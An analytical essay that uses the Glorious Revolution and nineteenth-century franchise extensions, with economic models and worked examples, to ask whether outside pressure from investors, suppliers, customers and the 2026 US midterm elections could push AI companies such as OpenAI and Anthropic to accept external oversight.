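Later researchers have questioned the evidence from interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries with weaker protection for property. Its rates also moved with Dutch ones, so some of the fall in the table may have had little to do with the English constitution.

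Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replied that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. A lender who doubts a king will mostly lend him less rather than charge him more, because a higher rate makes default more attractive. Defaulting on a one-year loan of 100 saves the king 110 if the rate is 10%, and 130 if it is 30%.

Cox also separated long-term loans from short-term ones. Nobody voluntarily made long-term loans to the Crown before the Revolution, but by 1715 it had almost £30 million of long-term debt. Long-term rates fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699. Short-term rates fell less, from about 10% to between 7% and 9%.

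The growth in borrowing is hard to explain without some increase in trust, but lenders could also see that tax receipts had doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700, so the government could afford to repay far more. France offered about 5% on long-term debt in the early 1690s, according to figures Cox took from the historian Stephan Epstein. Cox argues that absolute monarchs on the continent could borrow at such rates because they could raise taxes without a parliament's approval. Lenders may therefore trust a ruler with few limits if they expect him to have the money. The English Crown needed Parliament's backing because it could not raise the taxes alone.

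The economic historian Gregory Clark tested the wider claim that the Revolution made private property safer. If owners had feared that the king would seize their property, they would have demanded higher returns on it, and returns should have fallen after 1688. Clark examined returns on land, houses, private bonds and other assets held by charities between 1540 and 1837 and found no such fall. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama, 2026) adds that general rights to land had been secure since the thirteenth century.

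Cox conceded much of this. He thought the Stuarts had mainly attacked Parliament's rights, and that ordinary property was fairly safe throughout. But he argued that charities were unlikely targets for a greedy king, and that the Revolution did protect investments that depended on political permission, such as toll roads. This claim is narrower than North and Weingast's but better supported. Investors completed about as much work on roads and rivers between 1695 and 1709 as in the 85 years before the Revolution.

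Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, presented statistical evidence suggesting that the government's credibility after 1688 depended more directly on which party held power than on the constitution. In his account, the financial revolution became secure only in 1715, when a long period of Whig rule began. An earlier book by Stasavage suggested that English-style institutions would probably not have made the French government more credible, because the balance of political forces in France was different.

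Parliament's consent protected lenders only if its members wanted them repaid. North and Weingast partly allowed for this by stressing that Parliament represented the wealthy. Party mattered less for the limits on royal income, since Whigs and their Tory rivals could disagree about lenders and still both want to keep the king dependent. Cox noted that both parties agreed at once to grant the king his customs revenue only for short periods, and that neither wavered afterwards.

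### How clear limits help people act together

Many of Parliament's rights were old, and earlier kings had ignored them. According to Cox, Weingast argued in a 1997 chapter that the main change after 1688 was that people coordinated their support for these rights.

An invented example shows why coordination matters. A king takes 10 from the Whigs. They can get it back only if the Tories help them resist, and each party that resists loses 2. If the Whigs resist alone, they lose 12 instead of 10. The Tories have lost nothing yet and would lose 2 by helping a rival, but if they stay out, the king can take 10 from them next. Both parties would do better by agreeing to resist whenever he robs either of them, but each will resist only if it expects the other to.

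A clear rule makes that expectation easier to form, because Whigs and Tories can both see when the king has broken it. For example, the Bill of Rights of 1689 banned a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Cox pointed out that a king who planned to crush Parliament would then have to break the law early, which would give his opponents more time to organise.

The Stuarts had benefited from divisions among their opponents. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many of the towns with seats in Parliament, and those towns then elected 104 members, only one of whom was a Whig. James II then attacked his own Tory supporters by promoting Catholics and threatening the privileges of the Church of England. Koyama traced 66 Tories who had sat in James's Parliament of 1685 and in at least one Parliament during the earlier fight over his right to succeed. Of the 40 whose position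 on the Revolution is known, 22 actively supported it.

James had more than 30,000 soldiers by November 1688, but they did not save him once leading figures, such as the commander John Churchill, defected to William. Koyama thinks religion did more than money to unite James's opponents. A written rule cannot create such a common interest, but it can help people who already share one to act at the same time.

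### Conditions for a lasting limit

For a ruler to accept limits, he has to keep needing something from others. In the 1630s, higher customs duties almost freed Charles I from having to call Parliament. James II received most of his revenue for life. Parliament was more careful with William, granting him the customs for six months, then another six, and then a year. Cox estimated that the money Parliament could cut off was about 7% of James's annual revenue and 69% of William's. Even so, William refused to give Parliament control over new public debt until 1693, when he was desperate for money to fight France and part of his customs revenue was about to expire.

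The people who supply what the ruler needs must also be able to act together to withhold it. Charles II signed a secret treaty with Louis XIV of France and defaulted on his debts in 1672, as part of a plan to escape Parliament's control over his finances. AI companies also need outside capital, but one investor's refusal has little effect if another will invest.

The limit must also serve both sides. William got the money for his war, and Parliament gained a say in how he spent it. If he had gained nothing from the bargain, he would have had good reason to undermine it once his throne was secure.

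But Parliament won these limits only after a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the removal of James II. William had never held the powers he agreed to do without, and he gained a kingdom by agreeing. North and Weingast thought that fear of removal also helped make later monarchs respect the limits. Cox doubted this, because deposing a king was dangerous and Parliament could instead force out his ministers by threatening to withhold money. Parliament could use this safer method only after its side had replaced James, who refused to bargain, with William, who was willing to.

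## Why did nineteenth-century elites extend the vote?

The limits on the Crown after 1688 mainly protected property owners. In the nineteenth century, property owners gave up some of their own power. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time to people who had been too poor to qualify. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the government began to pay for schools, pensions and health insurance.

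A rich elite could expect poorer voters to tax it more heavily, so its decision to extend the vote needs explaining. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that the elites of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden feared revolution. The elites could offer the poor money, but the poor had reason to think the payments would stop once the danger passed. With the vote, poor people could set taxes themselves in later years.

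### The model

In the model, a rich elite starts with all the formal power. The poor majority can revolt only in some periods, because poor people find it hard to organise and may manage it only in unusual times, such as during a slump or after a lost war.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Share of the population that is poor (more than half) |
| h | Capital owned by each poor person |
| H | Average capital per person, counting rich and poor |
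| A | Income from a unit of capital in ordinary, taxable business |
| B | Income from a unit of capital kept where nobody can tax it (less than A) |
| q | Chance that revolt is possible in any given period |
| μ | Share of the country's capital that would survive a revolt in a threatened period |
| β | Discount factor, meaning the value today of 1 received next period |

Each period runs in the same order:

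1. Everyone learns whether revolt is possible.
2. The elite either extends the vote for good or keeps power and chooses a tax rate. The government shares the revenue equally among everyone.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and stay peaceful, they choose the tax rate.

A revolt in a threatened period always succeeds. The rich lose everything, and the poor divide what survives.

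People will move their capital out of taxable business if the tax rate goes above (A − B)/A, which limits what a poor person can gain from redistribution in one period to N = (A − B)(H − h).

An elite that keeps power will pay only when revolt is possible. Even if it pays the maximum every time, the poor will still revolt when

Ah + [1 − β(1 − q)] × N < μAH/λ

The left side is a poor person's own income plus the value of the payments, scaled down because they arrive only in periods when there is a threat of revolt. The right side is an equal share of what survives a revolt. If the poor have the vote, they receive N in every period, so the term in square brackets becomes 1. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that this is enough to prevent a revolt.

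The term in brackets grows with q, so payments can't prevent a revolt when q is below a threshold, q*. Greater inequality raises this threshold because it gives the poor more to gain by seizing the elite's property.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, the elite pays the poor 10 in each period when revolt is possible and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Revolt is possible in any later period with probability q. In a threatened period, the poor receive 10 at once and expect 10q in each later period. Those later payments are worth 90q today, so the whole promise is worth 10 + 90q.

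Suppose a revolt would be worth 60 to the poor, over and above their lives without any payments.

| Chance of a threat (q) | Value of payments | Value of a permanent right to 10 a period | Do payments prevent a revolt worth 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 | 100 | No |
| 0.5 | 55 | 100 | No |
| 5/9 | 60 | 100 | Just |
| 0.8 | 82 | 100 | Yes |

In every row, the elite pays 10 in a threatened period, and only the expected frequency of payment changes. At q = 0.2, the elite may sincerely want to offer more than 28. But it can't pay more than 10 now, and the poor know that it will prefer to pay nothing in the next quiet period.

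The poor have a commitment problem too. They might offer to compensate the rich for giving up power peacefully, but they would have no reason to keep paying once the rich could no longer threaten them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), on the prize Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, gives this as one reason bad institutions survive even when everyone could gain from replacing them.

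### Why a rare threat can force a bigger concession

In the model, the elite can more easily satisfy a majority with payments instead of the vote when that majority is organised well enough to threaten revolt often, because the threat forces the elite to keep paying. A majority that can rarely revolt cannot rely on future payments, so it has to secure something lasting, such as the vote, while it can.

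Acemoglu and Robinson used this argument to explain why Germany's rulers introduced a welfare state but kept control of the government, even though the country had the largest left-wing party in nineteenth-century Europe. Britain and France extended the vote, although their socialist parties and unions were weaker. The comparison isn't perfect, because all German men over 25 could vote after 1870. But landlords controlled rural voting and parliament could not appoint ministers, so the German elite withheld power over the government more than the vote itself.

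AI companies' pauses in 2026 resemble the payments in this model. The pauses followed incidents that drew outside attention, and the companies could end them when they chose.

### The correction

Acemoglu and Robinson originally concluded that the elite would always extend the vote when q was below q*. They corrected this in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). Acemoglu's MIT lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), give the revised result. When payments fall only slightly short, the elite extends the vote with some probability, and revolts sometimes happen.

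The worked example, with q = 0.2, helps explain why. If everyone expects the elite to extend the vote at the next threat, the poor value that prospect at 64 today, which is more than the 60 they would get from a revolt. They would rather wait, so the elite can safely delay. But if the elite always delays, the poor can expect only payments worth 28, so they revolt. Neither certain reform nor certain delay can last, so both sides have to act unpredictably.

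With these numbers, the original conclusion holds only when q is below 1/9. The outcome is uncertain when q is between 1/9 and 5/9, and payments are enough when q is above 5/9. The correction matters a good deal here, but the basic point about payments still holds.

Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2020), in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice*, commented on the correction. As their title suggests, an elite can share power by degrees instead of choosing between everything and nothing. In the example, it could grant the poor a permanent right to a smaller sum and top it up to 10 whenever revolt is possible. The smallest right that prevents a revolt depends on q:

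| Chance of a threat (q) | Permanent right needed, per period |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 5/9 | 0 |

The poor now gain nothing by waiting, because the elite's next offer will also be worth only 60. The elite can't safely delay, and it must grant a larger right when the threat is rarer.

The elite might instead promise 4.4 in quiet periods without creating a right. Acemoglu and Robinson considered promises of this kind in an appendix to their original paper. If the elite breaks such a promise, the poor will accept nothing less than the vote at the next threat. At q = 0.2, keeping the promise costs the elite 54 and breaking it costs 64, so the elite keeps its word. At q = 0.1, the elite would need to promise 5.1, but it would break that promise because keeping it would cost 55 and breaking it 47. Reputation can therefore replace a formal right when threats are fairly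 common, but not when they are very rare.

### When the elite can use force

The 2000 model leaves out repression. Acemoglu adds it in his lectures by letting the elite pay to make revolt impossible for one period.

In the example, when threats are rare (q = 0.1), the elite expects extending the vote to cost it 100. Repressing every threat at a cost of k each would cost 1.9k, so it will repress if k is below about 53. When q = 0.8, it can keep the peace by paying about 7.3 in each threatened period, and it will use force only if that costs less than the payments. An elite will therefore accept the most expensive repression when threats are rare, which is also when keeping the peace without force requires lasting concessions.

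This changes the effect of inequality, and Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges in this version of the model only when inequality is at intermediate levels. The poor have too little to gain from revolt to threaten the elite when inequality is low. If it is very high, the rich prefer repression because poor voters would tax them so heavily.

### Testing the theory on the 1832 Reform Act

The 1832 Act followed two decades of unrest, including the Luddite riots and the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

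Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, found that the passage joins two statements from different occasions and misdates the one about revolution, which Grey made in November 1830. Osborne also argued that by "revolution" Grey meant a drastic change to the electoral system, such as votes for all men. This seems the better reading in context. But Grey said in the same speech that restoring people's confidence in Parliament was essential for the country's safety, so he may also have been worried about unrest.

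A bigger difficulty is that the Act gave no vote to the farm labourers who had been rioting. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. In the model, extending the vote has no value as a commitment if the poor remain a minority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that adding a middle class could explain gradual reform.

In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck tested whether riots increased support for the Act. They used the Swing riots, an uprising of farm labourers that peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The second election was effectively a referendum on reform. The Whigs and Radicals supported the bill, and most Tories opposed it.

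Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. Reformers won a larger share of seats in 1831 where there had been more riots nearby, after accounting for their share in 1830. On the basic estimates, the riots explain about half of the increase in the reformers' average share.

Riots might have been more common in places already turning towards reform. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots spread along roads from Sevenoaks in Kent. They estimated the number of riots in each constituency from its travel time from Sevenoaks, and related that number to the vote. These estimates, and others that compared similar constituencies, were two to five times as large as the basic ones and can account for the whole increase. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before most of them.

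The travel-time method works only if distance from Sevenoaks had no effect on how votes changed except through the violence. The study is still good evidence that violence led voters to support reform, but it does not establish that they chose reform because the poor would not have believed a promise of payments.

Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examined the vote of 22 March 1831, when the House of Commons approved the first version of the Reform Bill by 302 to 301. It found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Some members also had selfish reasons to support the bill, especially if their county stood to gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence on members, but rural violence did not.

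The 1867 Act fits the model better. It came about a year after riots in London's Hyde Park, and it gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. Redistribution also followed fairly quickly. School enrollment among ten-year-olds rose from about 40% in 1870, when Parliament committed the government to providing universal education, to 100% by 1900.

### Evidence from other countries

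Aidt and Jensen studied extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938. As Acemoglu describes their method, they related the share of adults who could vote to a measure of revolutionary threat, allowing for the share in the previous period, lasting differences between countries and shocks common to all of them. Reform can itself affect unrest, so they also used upheavals in neighbouring countries, giving nearer ones more weight. People may learn from an upheaval next door that they could succeed too. But neighbours also share wars, slumps and political ideas, which could lead to reform without any threat of revolt. Acemoglu thinks some of the evidence from such studies is consistent with the theory, but that much remains to be done.

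Russia offers a more direct test of the odd prediction about rare threats. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger compared peasant unrest with the seats that peasants received in new local assemblies during the reforms of the 1860s. They used religious divisions to help predict unrest, assuming that these affected representation only through people's ability to act together. Peasants received less representation in districts where unrest had been more frequent. If elites simply gave more to whoever caused more trouble, we would expect the opposite. The assumption about religion is hard to check because religious divisions could also have influenced officials directly.

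The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judged the wider evidence to be strong that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic downturns and are more likely after large popular protests. Both patterns fit the theory, but they would also appear if protests overwhelmed a government before it could choose how to respond.

Treisman's *Democracy by mistake* (2020) examines every democratization since 1800 and finds that theories in which rulers choose to share power may help explain up to about a third of them. In the rest, rulers mostly lost control through their own mistakes. The model may therefore be a better description of what a clear-sighted elite would do than of what most elites did.

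### Elites with other reasons to share power

Acemoglu and Robinson thought both parties saw the reform of 1867 as inevitable and were competing to shape its details. Some historians have instead explained the 1867 Act by party competition, since the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli might have hoped that new voters would reward his party. But the Conservatives lost the next election, and the Act enlarged the electorate by 145% in the boroughs and only 45% in the counties, where the party was strongest.

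Lizzeri and Persico argued in 2004 that part of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would improve how governments spent money. In a simple example, only ten people can vote and the government has 100 to spend. It could spend this on clean water worth 12 to every citizen, or a politician could win by giving about 16.7 to each of six voters. The six would prefer the money, but the ten voters would then average only 10 each. If 100 people can vote, the politician needs 51 of them and can offer each less than 2, so promising clean water wins the election. Members of the elite who don't know whether they would be among the six therefore have reason to extend the vote.

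*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) makes a related argument about legal protection for property. A larger elite gains more from public goods, which many people can use at once, than from seizing other people's wealth. An elite can therefore change what it will want later by admitting new members. This can make a promise of good behaviour credible even though the elite gives up no power and faces no threat.

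Ansell and Samuels (2014) put more weight on newly wealthy groups that wanted protection from the state. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* similarly argues that the Whigs passed the 1832 Reform Act mainly to restrain the executive, continuing the settlement after 1688. On this account, they increased Parliament's control over the budget and reduced the influence that the Crown and its allies among the peers had over elections. They gave votes to taxpayers with property because these voters were numerous and independent enough to resist pressure.

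The same work objects that redistribution and public health spending began only decades after 1832. This counts against both Acemoglu and Robinson's theory and Lizzeri and Persico's as explanations of the first Reform Act. Concern about the executive is a better explanation, since the Act gave power to people with property and little to the poor.

The threat of revolution is a more convincing explanation for some later reforms. Sweden's Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 but gave way in late 1918, when workers were protesting at home and revolution had broken out in Russia and Germany.

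### How elites can offset a reform

The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, then removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledged that coups happen, but thought that excluding voters becomes difficult once those voters have formed parties.

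An elite may also leave the vote in place and get what it wants by other means. After the American Civil War, enslaved people in the South gained their freedom and black men gained the vote, but a repressive system of low-wage labour survived. Acemoglu and Robinson published a model of this problem in 2008, and Acemoglu explains the model in his lectures.

In this model, a small group of landowners earns more when workers are repressed than when they can bargain freely. The landowners can spend money on de facto (informal) power, for example through lobbying, bribery or private force. Citizens don't, because each of them would gain too little. Their power comes from their numbers, and it varies from year to year and is higher by a fixed amount under democracy. Whichever side is stronger decides how the labour market works and whether the country will be a democracy next year.

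Suppose there are five landowners and each spends 4 a year before democracy, or 20 in total. Democracy then adds 10 to the citizens' strength. Each landowner responds by spending 6, which raises the total to 30 and cancels the citizens' gain. The landowners now spend more but win as often as before.

The cancellation is exact because each landowner spends until one more unit would raise his expected income by only one unit. He gains the same amount from winning under either system, so he spends enough to have the same chance of victory under both. Let M be the number of landowners, η the citizens' extra strength under democracy and φ the power that one unit of spending buys. Each landowner then spends η/(φM) more under democracy, which raises the landowners' total power by η.

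The model also gives conditions under which an elite will win more often:

- The elite has fewer members, so each receives a larger share of the benefits.
- Its extra income from getting its way is larger.
- Money buys more influence.
- Democracy gives citizens a larger advantage. This is surprising, but the elite then has to spend more in every year of democracy and has more to gain by ending it.

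The first two conditions also suggest that a few AI companies earning large rents could afford to lobby hard against a law that limited them.

There is some indirect evidence that elites offset their loss of formal power. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson found in 2013 that democracies collect more tax, but democracy has little or no effect on inequality. In Britain, inequality did fall after the reforms of 1867 and 1884. The weak general effect on inequality could mean that elites offset their loss of power, but it could also mean that the middle class receives most of what democratic governments spend.

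A reform can have a lasting effect if it also reduces how much power each unit of spending buys. Landowners then no longer fully offset the citizens' advantage, and they win less often than before. Democracy can even become permanent if it gives citizens such a large advantage that landowners stop trying to overcome it. But under the same conditions, landowners may all keep spending if each expects the others to.

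## Do AI firms face pressure strong enough to make them concede?

William III accepted limits because he needed money for a war, and some nineteenth-century elites shared power because they feared revolt. AI companies also depend on investors, chip and electricity suppliers, staff and customers, and governments can restrict what they build.

Outsiders who supply something a company depends on can control the company only if they can withhold that supply together and want oversight in return. Suppliers who only want a better price will accept that instead of oversight.

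### Investors and lenders

OpenAI needs outside money more urgently than Anthropic does. It expects to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it takes in, about 80% above its earlier forecast, and to fall short by another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from The Information, which relied on people familiar with the company's finances.

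| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion, or $10.9 billion on an adjusted measure | $0.6 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for compute | About $750 billion by 2030 | $901 billion, some of it running to 2045 |
| Money on hand | More than $130 billion | About $131 billion before its share sale |
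| Latest fundraising | Seeking $20 billion | About $105 billion after fees |

OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from investor presentations and anonymous sources, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Most of Anthropic's figures come from its stock market filings.

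In a July presentation, OpenAI projected a total cash shortfall of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Subtracting the full $45 billion for 2026 still leaves $233 billion, about $100 billion more than OpenAI had at the end of September, so the company will have to raise more money from investors or lenders.

Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI cut back its latest funding round and gave them more time to decide. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, so it pays a lot to borrow. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The figure had not grown by the end of November.

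Anthropic became less dependent on investors when it listed its shares in November. The $81 billion offering was the largest on record, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Together with its earlier reserves, this money would give Anthropic about $236 billion, more than three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, even before counting revenue.

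Parliament kept William dependent by granting his customs revenue for limited periods instead of for life. Anthropic's new shareholders can't take back the money they paid, which makes it closer to the lifetime revenue that James II received. They also got little control. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the stock that the seven technology companies bought generally carries no votes. Unhappy shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later.

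OpenAI's need for new capital is the closest match to the Crown's need for loans. But Parliament feared the king's power and wanted a say in how he used it, whereas investors in OpenAI mainly want a return, which a pause would delay. They have some reason to care about safety, since a serious accident could ruin the company. But someone who invests $10 million can lose no more than that, even if the company does $10 billion of damage to outsiders.

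### Chips, power, staff and customers

Compute comes from fewer companies than capital does, so its suppliers could withhold it more easily. Anthropic warned investors that it competes for compute with larger companies that develop their own models, and that most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic also rents data centres from its rival SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. SpaceX could therefore disrupt Anthropic's work within three months by ending the contract.

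But suppliers have little reason to use this power to demand oversight. SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year in rent. Google and Nvidia, which sell Anthropic compute or chips, each agreed to buy $10 billion of its stock, so cutting Anthropic off would damage their own investment. A rival that cut Anthropic off would have trouble convincing anyone that it did so for safety.

Local governments can refuse permission for a data centre, and many residents want them to. But a company that is refused can build elsewhere or generate its own electricity. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators. A single town's refusal does a company little harm, but a ban across a state as large as Texas would be harder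 to avoid.

Skilled employees are hard to replace and can threaten to leave together, but they may use that power against overseers. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless its board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive.

Customers can leave an AI firm more easily than anyone else can. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn largely because its GPT-6.2 model disappointed customers. Two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), and customers that large could insist on independent safety tests. But most customers seem to care more about how good the model is than about such tests. A company that paused development would have an older model to sell, so pressure from customers may make it less willing to pause.

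### What if the firms stop needing anyone?

A company with large enough rents could pay for its own chips and would no longer need investors. Researchers have studied a similar problem in countries that depend on oil revenue. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used Iran as an example of a "rentier state", whose government receives a large income from abroad and so has less need to tax its people.

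Suppose a government spends 100 a year and raises 80 of it in taxes. If citizens withhold a quarter of their taxes, the government loses 20 and has to bargain with them. If oil provides 92 and taxes only 8, the same protest costs the government 2. It can ignore the protesters, or use the oil money to pay for police or gifts.

The evidence that oil harms democracy is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo replied in 2011, using records that go back to the nineteenth century, that countries had not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harm began only around the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and started to keep profits that had gone to foreign companies.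 If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the government or foreign companies keep the profits.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this theory to AI. People have bargaining power partly because companies and governments need their work. Drago and Laine argue that if AI can do most work more cheaply than people can, powerful people will get their income from AI and lose much of their reason to invest in everyone else.

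*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone tries to seize power. Companies replace workers to keep up with competitors, and governments come to rely on income from AI. As this happens, people lose the power to object by withholding their work or taxes, or by refusing to serve as soldiers.

The argument first requires AI to replace workers rather than make them more valuable. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Yet the company plans to spend some of the money from its share sale on hiring and keeping staff. Each employee may matter more for now, even if the company eventually needs fewer.

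AI must also earn much more than it costs. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, so it does not yet resemble a country with cheap oil. The big technology companies are closer, because they can pay for data centres from the profits of their other businesses. But even Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from investors in the autumn, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

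Governments would then have to replace citizens' taxes with money from AI. Taxes on personal income and wages still bring in roughly four-fifths of US federal revenue. A government that collected most of its money from AI companies would also be exercising a great deal of power over them. Rentier state theory predicts that citizens will lose influence over such a government, not that the companies will escape its control.

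The last step in the argument is that a government that doesn't need its citizens will stop serving them. Norway is the usual counterexample, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Voters might likewise tax AI profits and share them out, even if nobody needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would be enough, because governments have so far also needed voters as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. There has never been a democracy that didn't need its citizens in these ways, so the dispute can't be settled from experience.

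The rents argument therefore describes OpenAI in 2026 poorly, but it suggests that outsiders should bargain while the developers still need them. Norway's experience suggests that institutions hold up better if they exist before the money arrives.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, including a 180-day halt on construction in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio.

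Polls give very different impressions of how much AI affected the congressional results:

- In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, reported that 76% opposed a new data centre in their community.
- The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

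Both results can be true, because a voter may call AI a major factor and still name the cost of living when a pollster asks what mattered most. Party loyalty also limited the effect. Most Republicans opposed having a new data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The survey can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, because people might have opposed both data centres and Republicans out of a general dislike of big business or of President Trump.

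The same survey asked opponents to explain their view. About 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A company could answer many of these complaints with quieter buildings and cheaper electricity, without letting anyone inspect its models.

Texas shows how politicians can make a concession that does not last. Governor Greg Abbott, who had called the state the future centre of AI development, announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had called the pause one "in name only" and promised a proper moratorium.

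Democrats in Congress have promised to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, the government's policy on chip exports and Nvidia's leadership. Before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. The company evidently made that concession under pressure, but it could presumably withdraw it once the hearings are over.

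The new majority doesn't need the president's approval to order companies to hand over documents. Passing a law is harder, because Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 11 more senators and 31 more representatives to override him. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders have also lobbied against a special AI committee that would take over part of their work. For the next two years, the election may do more to help outsiders see what the companies are doing than to bind the companies.

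### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) fought over AI policy. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their spending and results:

| Network | Main backers | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
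| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | Stricter oversight | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future appears more successful, but it supported many candidates who were likely to win anyway. It lost most of its risky bets, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In South Carolina, the group and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

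Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Money may have contributed to his defeat, but the spending figures are weak evidence that it did, since Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million in his favour.

After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found from election filings that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network still had $34 million in late October, after spending $7.4 million on the general election. The network seems to have decided that open support from the AI industry could hurt a candidate, or that its money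 would do more in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known.

Some of the industry's leaders gave far more as individuals. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. These donors also care about taxes, cryptocurrency and other issues, so the totals do not measure spending on AI policy.

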